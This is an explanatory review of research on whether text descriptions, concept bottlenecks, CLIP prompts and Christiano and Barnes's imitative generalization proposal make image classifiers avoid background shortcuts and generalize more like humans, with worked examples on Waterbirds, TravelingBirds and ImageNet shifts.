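# Do natural-language class descriptions make image models generalize more like humans?

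## Shortcuts, distribution shift and three tests of human-like generalization

An image classifier is a computer model that sorts pictures into classes, such as species of bird. It learns from labeled photographs, and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. A person can also learn a class from a description, such as "a duck has webbed feet and a flat bill", and researchers have tried several ways to give image models the same kind of help. Whether this makes models generalize more like people depends on how they fail without it and on what "like people" means.

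The Waterbirds dataset is a simple example of the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or forest. The model has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear in forest. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on new images with the same mix, but 0% on images of waterbirds in forest and landbirds on water.

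The link between water and the label "waterbird" is a *spurious correlation* because it holds for most of the training images, but water behind a bird does not make it a waterbird. The background is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as a new mix of birds and backgrounds. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on data like the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy under changed conditions. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Waterbirds has four subgroups, one for each combination of bird type and background.

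Real networks can come close to the imaginary background-only classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds. After one pass through the training images, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. After 300 passes, it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. The failure has little effect on the average because only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The test images are more balanced, but the researchers weighted the average to match the training mix, so a model can misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point.

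Sagawa and colleagues also tested a remedy that uses no language. They trained the network to reduce its error on whichever group was doing worst, which raised worst-group accuracy after one pass through the training data from 6.7% to 86.0%. The method requires labeling the background of every training image. This makes it a useful comparison for text-based methods, because a sentence that names the background as the problem provides some of the same information.

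Small differences on this benchmark deserve caution, however, because three of the species labeled as waterbirds are landbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that two methods got a better worst-group score on a deliberately shifted version of the dataset than on the original, and attributes this to the wrong labels.

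### Why more of the same images do not help

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy experiment to show where shortcuts come from. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two classes, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons moved.

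Testing on more images of the original kind could not have exposed this, because all three rules classify those images correctly. Nothing in the training images marks shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem outside the laboratory, including networks that fail to recognize cows on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

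People, too, recognize objects faster in expected surroundings, but missing context impairs their recognition much less than it impairs a model's. They also know which rule they are supposed to follow. A model has to get that knowledge from something other than the images, and a class description, such as one that mentions webbed feet, can provide it.

### Being right where people are right

"Generalizing like a human" can mean at least three things. A model might stay accurate under distribution shifts where people stay accurate, use the cues people use, or make the mistakes people make. Researchers measure each separately.

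Work on accuracy after a shift usually starts from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Five other test sets use some or all of ImageNet's classes but change the pictures:

- ImageNetV2 consists of 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
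- For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes, and ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on ordinary photographs to 63.9%.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes and comes from Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.
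- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs in 200 classes that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 got them wrong, although people get about 90% right.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles, and Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet.

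All five borrow ImageNet's classes, unlike WILDS, a collection that includes wildlife, satellite and tissue images.

Raw accuracy on these sets can be misleading. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. Its lead may come entirely from its higher accuracy on ImageNet.

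*Effective robustness* removes that advantage. Write acc1(f) for model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc2(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. Then:

effective robustness = acc2(f) − b(acc1(f))

Here b is a baseline curve that gives the expected shifted accuracy for a given standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit it to 78 ImageNet models with no special training for robustness. The relationship is very regular for ImageNetV2, where Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new photographs is about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore get about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

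Those numbers match published results. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a 12-point drop for most ImageNet models and a 6-point drop for CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. The paper attributes CLIP's robustness to its varied training images. People score about the same on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. To be as consistent as people, a model at 75% would need an effective robustness of 12 points, so 6 points gets it halfway.

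Effective robustness can rise while a model's accuracy on shifted images falls. Taori and colleagues studied networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to an image. On one test built from neighboring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same networks without the special training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy *relative robustness* and argue that a useful method should improve both measures.

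### Using the cues people use

A model could stay accurate after a distribution shift by relying on cues that no person would use. The best-known test for this sets shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures by repainting one object in the surface pattern of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers sorted the networks' answers into the same 16 categories.

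*Shape bias* is the share of shape decisions among all the decisions that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a model picks the shape's class on 300 pictures, the texture's class on 500, and something else on the rest. Its shape bias is 300/800, or 37.5%. In the original experiment, people scored about 96% and ResNet-50 about 22%.

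The formula drops every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures therefore gets the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A higher score may only mean that the model has become worse at recognizing textures. Many of the pictures are also hard to recognize. When Kim and colleagues let standard convolutional networks like ResNet-50 answer with any ImageNet class, the networks recognized the shape in an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

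The human figure is also open to question. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the icons on the response screen may have biased unsure participants toward shape. The same paper notes that the "texture" in these pictures also contains color and bits of outline.

Shape and texture are also only two of the cues a model can use. A network with a perfect shape bias could still call every bird on a lake a waterbird. Researchers can only find out whether a model relies on the background by varying it, as the Waterbirds dataset does.

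### Making the mistakes people make

Two observers, human or model, can be equally accurate and still misclassify completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced *error consistency* in *Beyond accuracy* to measure how much two observers' errors overlap beyond what would be expected from their accuracies alone.

Take two viewers who are each right on 80% of images. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be right on 64% of images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They would therefore match on 68% by chance. Now suppose that they are in fact both right or both wrong on 84%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

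kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

These viewers both fail on 12 of 100 images, where chance would give 4. A kappa of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a negative kappa means they tend to fail on different images. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two viewers are equally accurate, kappa can be read as the share of responses one would copy from the other while answering the rest independently, so a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to copying half.

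A high kappa does not prove that two viewers work the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this to sorting algorithms, which can produce identical output through different steps. Kappa also depends only on whether each answer was right, so if a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes the same cat for a truck, the two count as agreeing.

Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If a person is right on 80% of images and a model is right on 95%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the person misses every image the model misses. This limit matters because models are now often more accurate than people. On a silhouette test in *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), 34 of 45 models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 matched the error consistency between one person and another.

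The estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval around kappa can be 0.2 wide. When they reanalyzed earlier comparisons, they still found the gap between people and models, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

### How CLIP turns words into a classifier

Many attempts to help image models with text build on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (Radford et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and its text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. CLIP measures how well the picture and text match by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in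 the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP is trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. It computes the similarity between every image and every text in a batch. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower it for all other combinations.

To classify a new picture, a user writes a short text for each class, often little more than its name. CLIP computes the similarity between the picture and each text, multiplies each similarity by a constant, and converts the results into probabilities. The constant magnifies small differences in similarity. If it is 100, the highest value allowed in training, similarities of 0.30 for "waterbird" and 0.28 for "landbird" become probabilities of about 88% and 12%.

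This is called *zero-shot classification* because it needs no training images for the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled examples.

The texts effectively are the classifier, so changing a sentence changes the classifier without retraining. But mentioning webbed feet in a sentence doesn't guarantee that CLIP will use them to classify an image. CLIP was trained only to match texts with images, and if texts about webbed feet tend to come with pictures of lakes, the lake helps with the match.

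### Where text can enter

Researchers have added text to image models at four points. Adding text at any of these points can also introduce something other than the meaning of the words, such as extra labels, more varied images or the averaging of several predictions.

- As a bottleneck: the model first scores named concepts, such as "webbed feet", and then predicts the class from those scores alone.
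- As a training signal: the model learns to match images with captions, as CLIP does, or to predict the captions.
- As a prompt: a user gives a trained model class descriptions or instructions, which Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used to push models toward shape or texture.
- As a correction: a person describes the shortcut in plain words, such as "water in the background", and a procedure uses that text to reduce the model's reliance on it.

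## Attributes and concept bottlenecks, 2009 to 2020

The bottleneck is the oldest of these approaches, and it began with tables instead of sentences. Each class had a row and each attribute had a column. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009), Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling used lists of attributes to recognize animals. Kumar and colleagues did similar work on faces the same year. Animals with Attributes 2, a later dataset of this kind, covers 50 animals and 85 attributes, including "stripes", "paws" and "flippers" (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, 2025).

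The table lets a model name an animal that was missing from its training images. The model first learns to detect each attribute from photographs of other animals, so it can learn "stripes" from pictures of tigers. A person then adds a row for the new animal, in this example a zebra. Suppose the detectors give a photograph a probability of 0.9 for stripes, 0.2 for paws and 0.1 for flippers. If the model treats the attributes as independent, "zebra" (stripes, no paws, no flippers) scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. "Tiger", which differs only in having paws, scores 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.16, so the model answers "zebra". This is zero-shot classification, as with CLIP, but the class description is a row of yes-or-no values.

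A table like this can also lead a model to rely on shortcuts. Some of the 85 attributes are places, such as "water" and "plains", so their detectors learn the background by design. Others, such as "solitary", are hard to see in a photograph, so their detectors can only learn whatever tends to appear alongside them.

Neural networks that learned to predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate than attribute models, according to Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Attributes remained popular mainly for classes with few training images. An attribute model can use only the attributes in its table, while an end-to-end network can use any feature that helps. In tests by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues on photographs of birds, a model that relied on 112 attributes was right 71.0% of the time, about the same as a network without attributes. With only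 22 attributes, its accuracy fell to 56.5%.

### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh and colleagues put the attributes inside a neural network. Their model computes f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into a score for each of k named concepts, and f turns those scores into a label. They called it a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) because f receives only those scores. To convert an ordinary network, they resized one of its layers to k units and trained each unit to match one concept.

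Training minimizes two losses, which are measures of error. L_C adds up the errors on the k concepts, and L_Y measures the error on the label. With c for the true concepts and y for the true label, Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- *Independent*: g minimizes L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimizes L_Y(f(c), y). In training, f receives only true concepts, but at test time it has to work with g's predictions.
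- *Sequential*: g trains in the same way, and f then minimizes L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- *Joint*: f and g train together to minimize L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The number λ sets the weight of the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes a standard network that ignores the concept labels, and as λ grows very large, it becomes the sequential model. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for birds. Joint training lets the label loss reshape the concept scores. This can improve accuracy, but it can also make the scores carry information that the concept names do not cover, a problem known as *leakage*.

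### One description for every bird of a species

The bird experiments used CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, who were not bird experts, had marked 312 attributes in the photographs, such as wing color and beak shape. They often disagreed, for instance on whether a belly was red or rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues settled this by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, they labeled every crow that way. They then kept the 112 attributes that applied to at least 10 species.

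The majority vote turned the annotations back into a table with one row per species. A bird's species determines all 112 of its concept labels, so the labels add no information about the individual photograph. A young bird gets the majority colors of its species even if its own are different, and a wing hidden behind a branch is still labeled black if that is the majority label for the species.

Here too, the network receives "black wings" only as a column of zeros and ones, and it would learn exactly the same thing without the column's name. The meaning of the words affects the labels earlier, when people choose attributes that they can see in many birds and decide which species have them.

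The names become useful again after training, because a person can correct a wrong concept score and let f recompute the label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added noise to the CUB images, which lowered a plain bottleneck's accuracy from 71.0% to 14.4%. Correcting every concept raised accuracy to 98.0%, with or without noise. However, the corrections came from the species table, and a complete row is almost enough to identify the species, so the result is weak evidence about how well the model recognizes birds on its own.

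### The TravelingBirds test

Koh and colleagues built a second dataset, TravelingBirds, to find out whether bottlenecks rely less on the background. They cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. In training, each species had its own randomly chosen category of place. For the test, they shuffled the categories among the species. For example, black-billed cuckoos appeared on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in the test.

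TravelingBirds is harsher than Waterbirds because none of its training images break the pattern, compared with 5% in Waterbirds. A classifier that recognized only the background could get every training image right and every test image wrong.

| Model | Error on CUB | Error on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
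| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks' error rates were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the standard network's on ordinary photographs, but 13.1 to 14.5 points lower on TravelingBirds. The variation between training runs was at most about 2 points, which is too small to explain the gain on TravelingBirds.

Koh and colleagues trained separate models for the two columns, though, one set on CUB and the other on TravelingBirds. The standard network's error rates of 17.5% and 62.7% therefore do not show how much a single model's error rose when the backgrounds changed. They also did not report the error rate on new images with the training backgrounds, which is needed to calculate effective robustness or how much accuracy each model lost when the backgrounds changed.

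The standard network still classified 37.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species, so it had clearly learned a good deal about birds as well as backgrounds. The bottleneck models were right about half the time, and their remaining errors may also have come from relying on backgrounds.

The concept scores also got worse, with error rates rising from 3.1% to 3.4% on CUB to 6.9% to 7.2% on TravelingBirds. An error rate of 7% is not far below the rate of about 10% that a model would get by always answering "absent", since the average concept is absent about nine times out of ten.

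### Why shared concepts might help

Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Each species has a different background in training, so a concept shared by several species appears against several backgrounds and is less correlated with any one of them.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 species have black wings and that every species has the same number of images. Each species appears against exactly one kind of place, so the correlation between "cuckoo" and "forest path" is a perfect 1. If cuckoos are among the 40, forest paths make up only one in 40 of the images with black wings. The correlation between "black wings" and "forest path" is then:

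(0.005 − 0.005 × 0.2) / √(0.005 × 0.995 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14

Here 0.005 is the share of images that show a forest path, all of which also show black wings, and 0.2 is the share of all images that show black wings. So the explanation is right about any single background.

But the backgrounds together still determine the concept completely. In the training images, every bird on a forest path is a cuckoo, and every cuckoo is labeled as having black wings. The rule "black wings if the place is one of these 40" is therefore correct for every training image, and the same kind of rule exists for each of the other 111 concepts. These rules work because the majority vote gave all birds of a species the same concepts. If the labels had recorded what was visible in each photograph, some cuckoos on forest paths would not have been labeled as having black wings, and the background rule would have made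 mistakes.

A bottleneck can therefore fit its training data perfectly using only the background, just as a standard network can. The gain has to come from which rule is easier to learn. A network can name the species by learning that forest paths go with cuckoos, which may well be easier than telling apart 200 species, some very similar. To predict black wings from the background, it has to learn 40 unrelated places, whereas recognizing the wings themselves requires only one visible property that all 40 species share. As with the stars and moons, more than one rule fits the training images, and concept labels may make the network more likely to learn the rule based on the bird.

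The advantage is only a matter of degree. A network that has learned to recognize all 200 kinds of place can work out all 112 concepts from them, so the effort of learning the places is shared across many concepts. This could be one reason the bottlenecks still failed on half the test images.

A good test of this account would be to scramble the table, so that each concept belongs to 40 species picked at random instead of 40 that look alike in some way. Each concept would be just as weakly correlated with any one background, so if sharing concepts across species is enough, the scrambled table should help as much as the real one. If the gain depends on an easier rule, the scrambled table should help much less, because the model would have to learn a list of 40 unrelated species for each concept. Koh and colleagues did not run this test, which would show whether it matters that the concepts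 describe birds or only that species share them.

Their TravelingBirds comparison also leaves out a *multitask* network, which learns the concepts as a side task but doesn't have to use them to predict the species. On ordinary CUB, this network had the lowest error, 16.2%. The concept labels evidently helped there even without a bottleneck, and they might account for some of the gain on TravelingBirds too.

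Two later methods come closer to separating these ingredients. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) describe each class with a few features, typically five, that it shares with other classes. An optimization procedure picks the features, which have no names and need no attribute labels. They also used TravelingBirds, but first cropped the images to the bird. This removes much of the background, so the experiment does not directly test Koh and colleagues' explanation.

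The other method uses only class labels, without descriptions or shared concepts. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained networks to hide most of their own image features from the classifier. On Waterbirds and TravelingBirds, the researchers limited the visible part to 25% or 35% of the image area, and they report that this improved accuracy when backgrounds changed. The method still builds in the human assumption that the useful evidence fills a small part of the image.

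### The choice of concepts

Koh and colleagues warn that a bottleneck's robustness depends on the concepts and the kind of shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. If only one species has a concept, for example, the concept's label is the species label under another name, and the background predicts both equally well. Keeping only attributes shared by at least 10 species ruled this out for CUB.

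A concept can also name the shortcut. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests this on Waterbirds with two kinds of bottleneck. Retraining them with only bird concepts raised worst-group results by 6 to 13 points. Retraining them with only background concepts lowered those results by 8 to 12 points, while accuracy on the training groups hardly changed. The meaning of the words clearly mattered, because a person had to read the names to separate bird concepts from background concepts.

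Deleting the background concepts from a finished model, without retraining, worked less well. Accuracy on landbirds over water rose by about 40 points, but accuracy on waterbirds fell by 23 points on land and 53 points on water. The model had relied so heavily on the background to recognize waterbirds that it had little else to use once those concepts were deleted.

Whether bottlenecks help also depends on the kind of shift. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, tested seven kinds of image damage on CUB, including blur, snow and fog. The standard network averaged 63.3% accuracy, and Koh and colleagues' three bottlenecks averaged between 61.8% and 63.4%. The images had no planted shortcut for the concepts to counteract, and the bottlenecks brought essentially no benefit. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), which tested other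 changes to the images on CUB and one more dataset, similarly found that bottlenecks did not consistently make models more robust, though they changed which disturbances the models were vulnerable to.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that bottlenecks can predict concepts accurately while relying on the wrong parts of the image, so concept accuracy is not a reliable guide to a good set of concepts either.

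### Later tests with changed backgrounds

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also proposed coop-CBM, a bottleneck with an additional output that predicts the species directly from the same features used to predict the concepts. This output is used only during training, and the final label still comes from the concept scores alone. Coop-CBM therefore combines the multitask network with a bottleneck. On ordinary CUB it reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for a joint bottleneck and 82.3% for a standard network.

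For their background test, they placed the birds on plain colors instead of using TravelingBirds. Each species had its own color, which appeared behind it in 80% of the training images and 30% of the shifted test images. On the shifted test, the standard network scored 27.7%, the three older bottlenecks between 30.8% and 32.9%, and coop-CBM 35.4%. An extra loss that pushes the features of different concepts apart raised coop-CBM's score to 36.2%. The order is the same as in Koh and colleagues' experiment, but the older bottlenecks beat the standard network by only 3 to 5 points, and the reported uncertainties are between 2 and 3 points.

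These figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the test. The standard network scored 86.9% on unshifted images, where 80% of the backgrounds matched. Even if it classified all of those correctly, it must also have classified about a third of the mismatched images correctly. At the same success rates, it should have scored at least 54% on the shifted test, about twice its actual score. The two test sets probably differed in more than the share of matching colors.

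Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, trained models on ordinary CUB photographs and tested them on the TravelingBirds test images. The models had no planted shortcut to learn, so the experiment measures how much they depend on natural backgrounds. Coop-CBM's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 59.1%. A plain bottleneck fell from 74.2% to the same 59.1%, so coop-CBM lost the advantage it had on ordinary photographs. The researchers' own model, which tries to separate concept features from everything else in the image, did best at 64.0%. They did not include a standard network, so the results cannot show whether a bottleneck helped.

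The plain bottleneck also scored 59.1% on black backgrounds. Black backgrounds contain no cues to the wrong species, so misleading backgrounds were not the main cause of its drop. The model may have relied on the birds' usual surroundings, or the cut-out birds may have looked too different from those in its training photographs.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the original kind of test in 2025, with the shortcut present in training. They compared plain bottlenecks with *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. Those numbers depend on the image, so they can carry information unrelated to the concept. This usually raises accuracy on ordinary images. But after the backgrounds changed, plain bottlenecks did better than the looser models when all 112 concepts were available and nobody corrected the concept predictions. The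 researchers think a fixed representation for each concept helps because it blocks everything else in the image, including the background.

One of their own results fits this poorly. A hybrid model with 50 extra, unlabeled scores in its bottleneck also beat their new model, MixCEM, on the shifted images, although those scores could have carried the background.

MixCEM is designed to close the side channel only when necessary. It gives each concept a fixed part and a part that depends on the image, and multiplies the latter by 1 − H, where H measures the uncertainty of the concept prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model gives "black wings" a probability of 50%, H is 1 and the image-dependent part vanishes. At 99%, H is about 0.08 and most of that part remains. This makes sense for noisy images, which make the model unsure. With a planted background, the model may instead be confident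 about the wrong concept, since every kind of place appeared in its training images. That might be why MixCEM trailed the plain bottlenecks on TravelingBirds. When the researchers cut the number of concepts to 22, MixCEM was the most accurate model both before and after the shift.

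## A proposal to let text carry human assumptions, 2020 to 2021

In a concept bottleneck, the meaning of the words matters only when people choose and label the concepts. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a scheme in which people would read a text and use it to label new data themselves. He observed that neural networks learn some rules rather than others for reasons that have little to do with what people find plausible, such as how easily training finds them. His example was forecasting, while Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explained a simplified version with photographs of dogs and called it *imitative generalization*. She hoped it would eventually help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but the dog example is an ordinary case of distribution shift.

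### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes's example uses two sets of dog photographs, one labeled by breed and one unlabeled. The people available to label the second set are familiar with dogs but do not know all the breeds. Every husky in the first set stands on snow, while some in the second set stand on grass.

At least two rules fit the labeled photos equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a photo shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. Barnes argues that a network has no built-in reason to prefer the first rule, but people do, even if they have never heard of huskies. This preference is part of their *prior*, or how plausible they find each hypothesis before they look at the data.

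Imitative generalization searches for written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that also lead people to the right labels. The best instructions, z*, maximize this sum:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is the probability that people give to the instructions in advance. P(y | x, z) is the probability that they give to label y for photo x if they assume that the instructions are correct. The sum runs over all the labeled photos. The procedure has four steps:

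1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, usually by comparing two at a time, and how well each label fits a photo under given instructions. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, because people could not go through every photo again for every candidate.
2. A search program uses these models to look for z*. People keep judging new candidates during the search, so that the models stay accurate for the kind of text under consideration.
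3. People read z* and label a random sample of the new photos, including some huskies on grass.
4. Another model learns from those labels and classifies the rest of the new photos.

The final model faces no distribution shift, because it learns from a random sample of the photos it has to classify. People have already generalized from the snow photos to the grass photos. As Christiano put it, "The generalization is now coming entirely from human beliefs". He later accepted in the comments that the scheme ensures good answers only on average, so very rare failures could go unnoticed, and that an image classifier built this way would still be vulnerable to tiny image changes designed to fool it.

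### How the prior decides, and when it fails

Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Suppose there are 100 labeled photos, and people who follow either rule give the correct label a probability of 90% on each photo. Before seeing any photos, they give the wolf-like description a probability of one in 1,000 and the pixel rule one in a billion. With logarithms to base 10, the totals are:

| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
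|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −3.0 | −9.0 |
| Log likelihood of the 100 labels | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Total | −7.6 | −13.6 |

The wolf-like description scores 6 points higher than the pixel rule on a base-10 log scale, entirely because of its higher prior. To match that score, the pixel rule would have to fit the labels a million times better. With 100 photos it cannot, because even a perfect fit would add only 4.6 points.

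But the prior counts only once, while every photo adds to the likelihood. If the pixel rule fitted perfectly, it would become more probable than the wolf-like description with 132 photos. With 1,000 photos, it would need an average probability of about 91.3% per photo, compared with 90% for the description. Such a small advantage is quite possible, because some other breeds also look like wolves. If they all happened to stand on grass in the training photos, the background would distinguish them where the description could not.

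A mixture of the two rules is harder to exclude. If people give "a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, usually on snow" a prior of one in 10,000, and it raises the probability of the correct label to 95%, its total is −6.2, which is higher than the pure description's. People have no reason to reject it, since it sounds sensible and is true of every husky in the training set. A person who sees a husky on grass can still recognize it, because "usually" allows exceptions. The scheme therefore depends on the reader's judgment as well as on the prior.

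### A human reader and a model reader

In imitative generalization, a person reads the final description and applies it to the new photos. In most later experiments with text, a model such as CLIP does both.

A model may still use the shortcut when it matches images to a sensible description. Snow could raise CLIP's score for "a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog", just as lakes could help it match texts about webbed feet. The description would then work much like the pixel rule. Nobody could tell by reading it, because whether a text sounds plausible to people reveals little about which pixels raise a model's score. The same caution applies to later methods that build assumptions taken from text into a trained medical model.

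Imitative generalization also uses models to imitate human readers during the search. A shortcut does less harm at this stage because, on the labeled photos, a model that relies on the snow gives the same answers as a person who relies on the dog. Christiano told a commenter that a model trained only on the old data should not make predictions about the new data, so people have to label part of the new set.

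In *The Curious Layperson*, Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to match bird photographs to expert texts about 50 species. CLIP did worse when they removed the species names from the texts, and they concluded that its training data had probably included expert labels. Removing the names would not have made the task harder for a person who knew none of the birds, so the result is one sign that CLIP does not use descriptions as a layperson would.

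### How much a description tells a person

Barnes expected that explaining to a person in words how to recognize a breed would be much harder than showing examples, because people recognize many things without being able to name the features they use. She suggested adding diagrams to the text.

*Learning Models for Object Recognition from Natural Language Descriptions* (Wang, Markert and Everingham, 2009) tested how well people can identify butterflies from a written description. Each of the 253 participants read one description from an online nature guide and tried to pick the matching butterfly from ten photos, each of a different species. The participants were mainly computer science staff and students, and none considered themselves butterfly experts. Each did the task only once, so they could not learn from the photos. Native English speakers were right 72% of the time and non-native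 speakers 51%, compared with 10% for guessing.

The hardest species was *Heliconius charitonius*, which only 31% of native speakers identified. Its description was short. Participants understood the words, but the "lemon-yellow" bands it mentioned usually look white in the photos.

Wang and colleagues also built a program that extracted colors and spots from the same descriptions. It was right 54.4% of the time, but it got every photo of *Heliconius charitonius* wrong, partly because it also mistook the yellow bands for white. Its accuracy is only roughly comparable with people's, since the program chose among ten descriptions for one photo, while people chose among ten photos for one description. An operator also marked points on each photo, typically about eight, to separate the butterfly from its background, which removed the most obvious source of shortcuts.

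Choudhury and colleagues tested a longer chain on CUB, in which a model matched non-expert crowdworkers' descriptions of the photographs to expert texts from Wikipedia and specialist websites. The correct species ranked first for 11.9% of the photos and in the top five for 37.5%. When a captioning model wrote the descriptions instead, the figures were 7.9% and 28.6%. Guessing would give 0.5% and 2.5%. The results show that much can get lost between a layperson's description and an expert's, even when people write the first one. They don't measure how well a person could use the expert texts, because a model did all the matching.

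### Finding the text and judging it

Barnes called imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and one of her main worries was how to search for a good text. Networks are trained through many tiny adjustments to their numbers, each chosen to reduce the error, but this method cannot be applied directly to text because words cannot change by tiny amounts. Both she and Christiano suggested that people could propose and revise texts while a model learns to do the same by imitation. Christiano added that the scheme could compete only if the search were nearly as easy as training an ordinary network.

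The text might also have to be extremely long to hold everything a good vision model has learned. Barnes therefore considered replacing it with a network whose parts carry written labels, such as "dog ears". But a snow detector labeled "husky" would fit the training photos just as well as a real husky detector. A person would have to see from the network's structure that snow alone could trigger it.

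Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements. In the invented example above, if people had given the pixel rule one chance in 10,000 instead of one in a billion, it could have won by fitting just 22 photos perfectly. Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at this, but replied that there is no better prior available than the best judgment of people with AI assistance. If those people trusted a network's prior more than their own, they could choose to use it.

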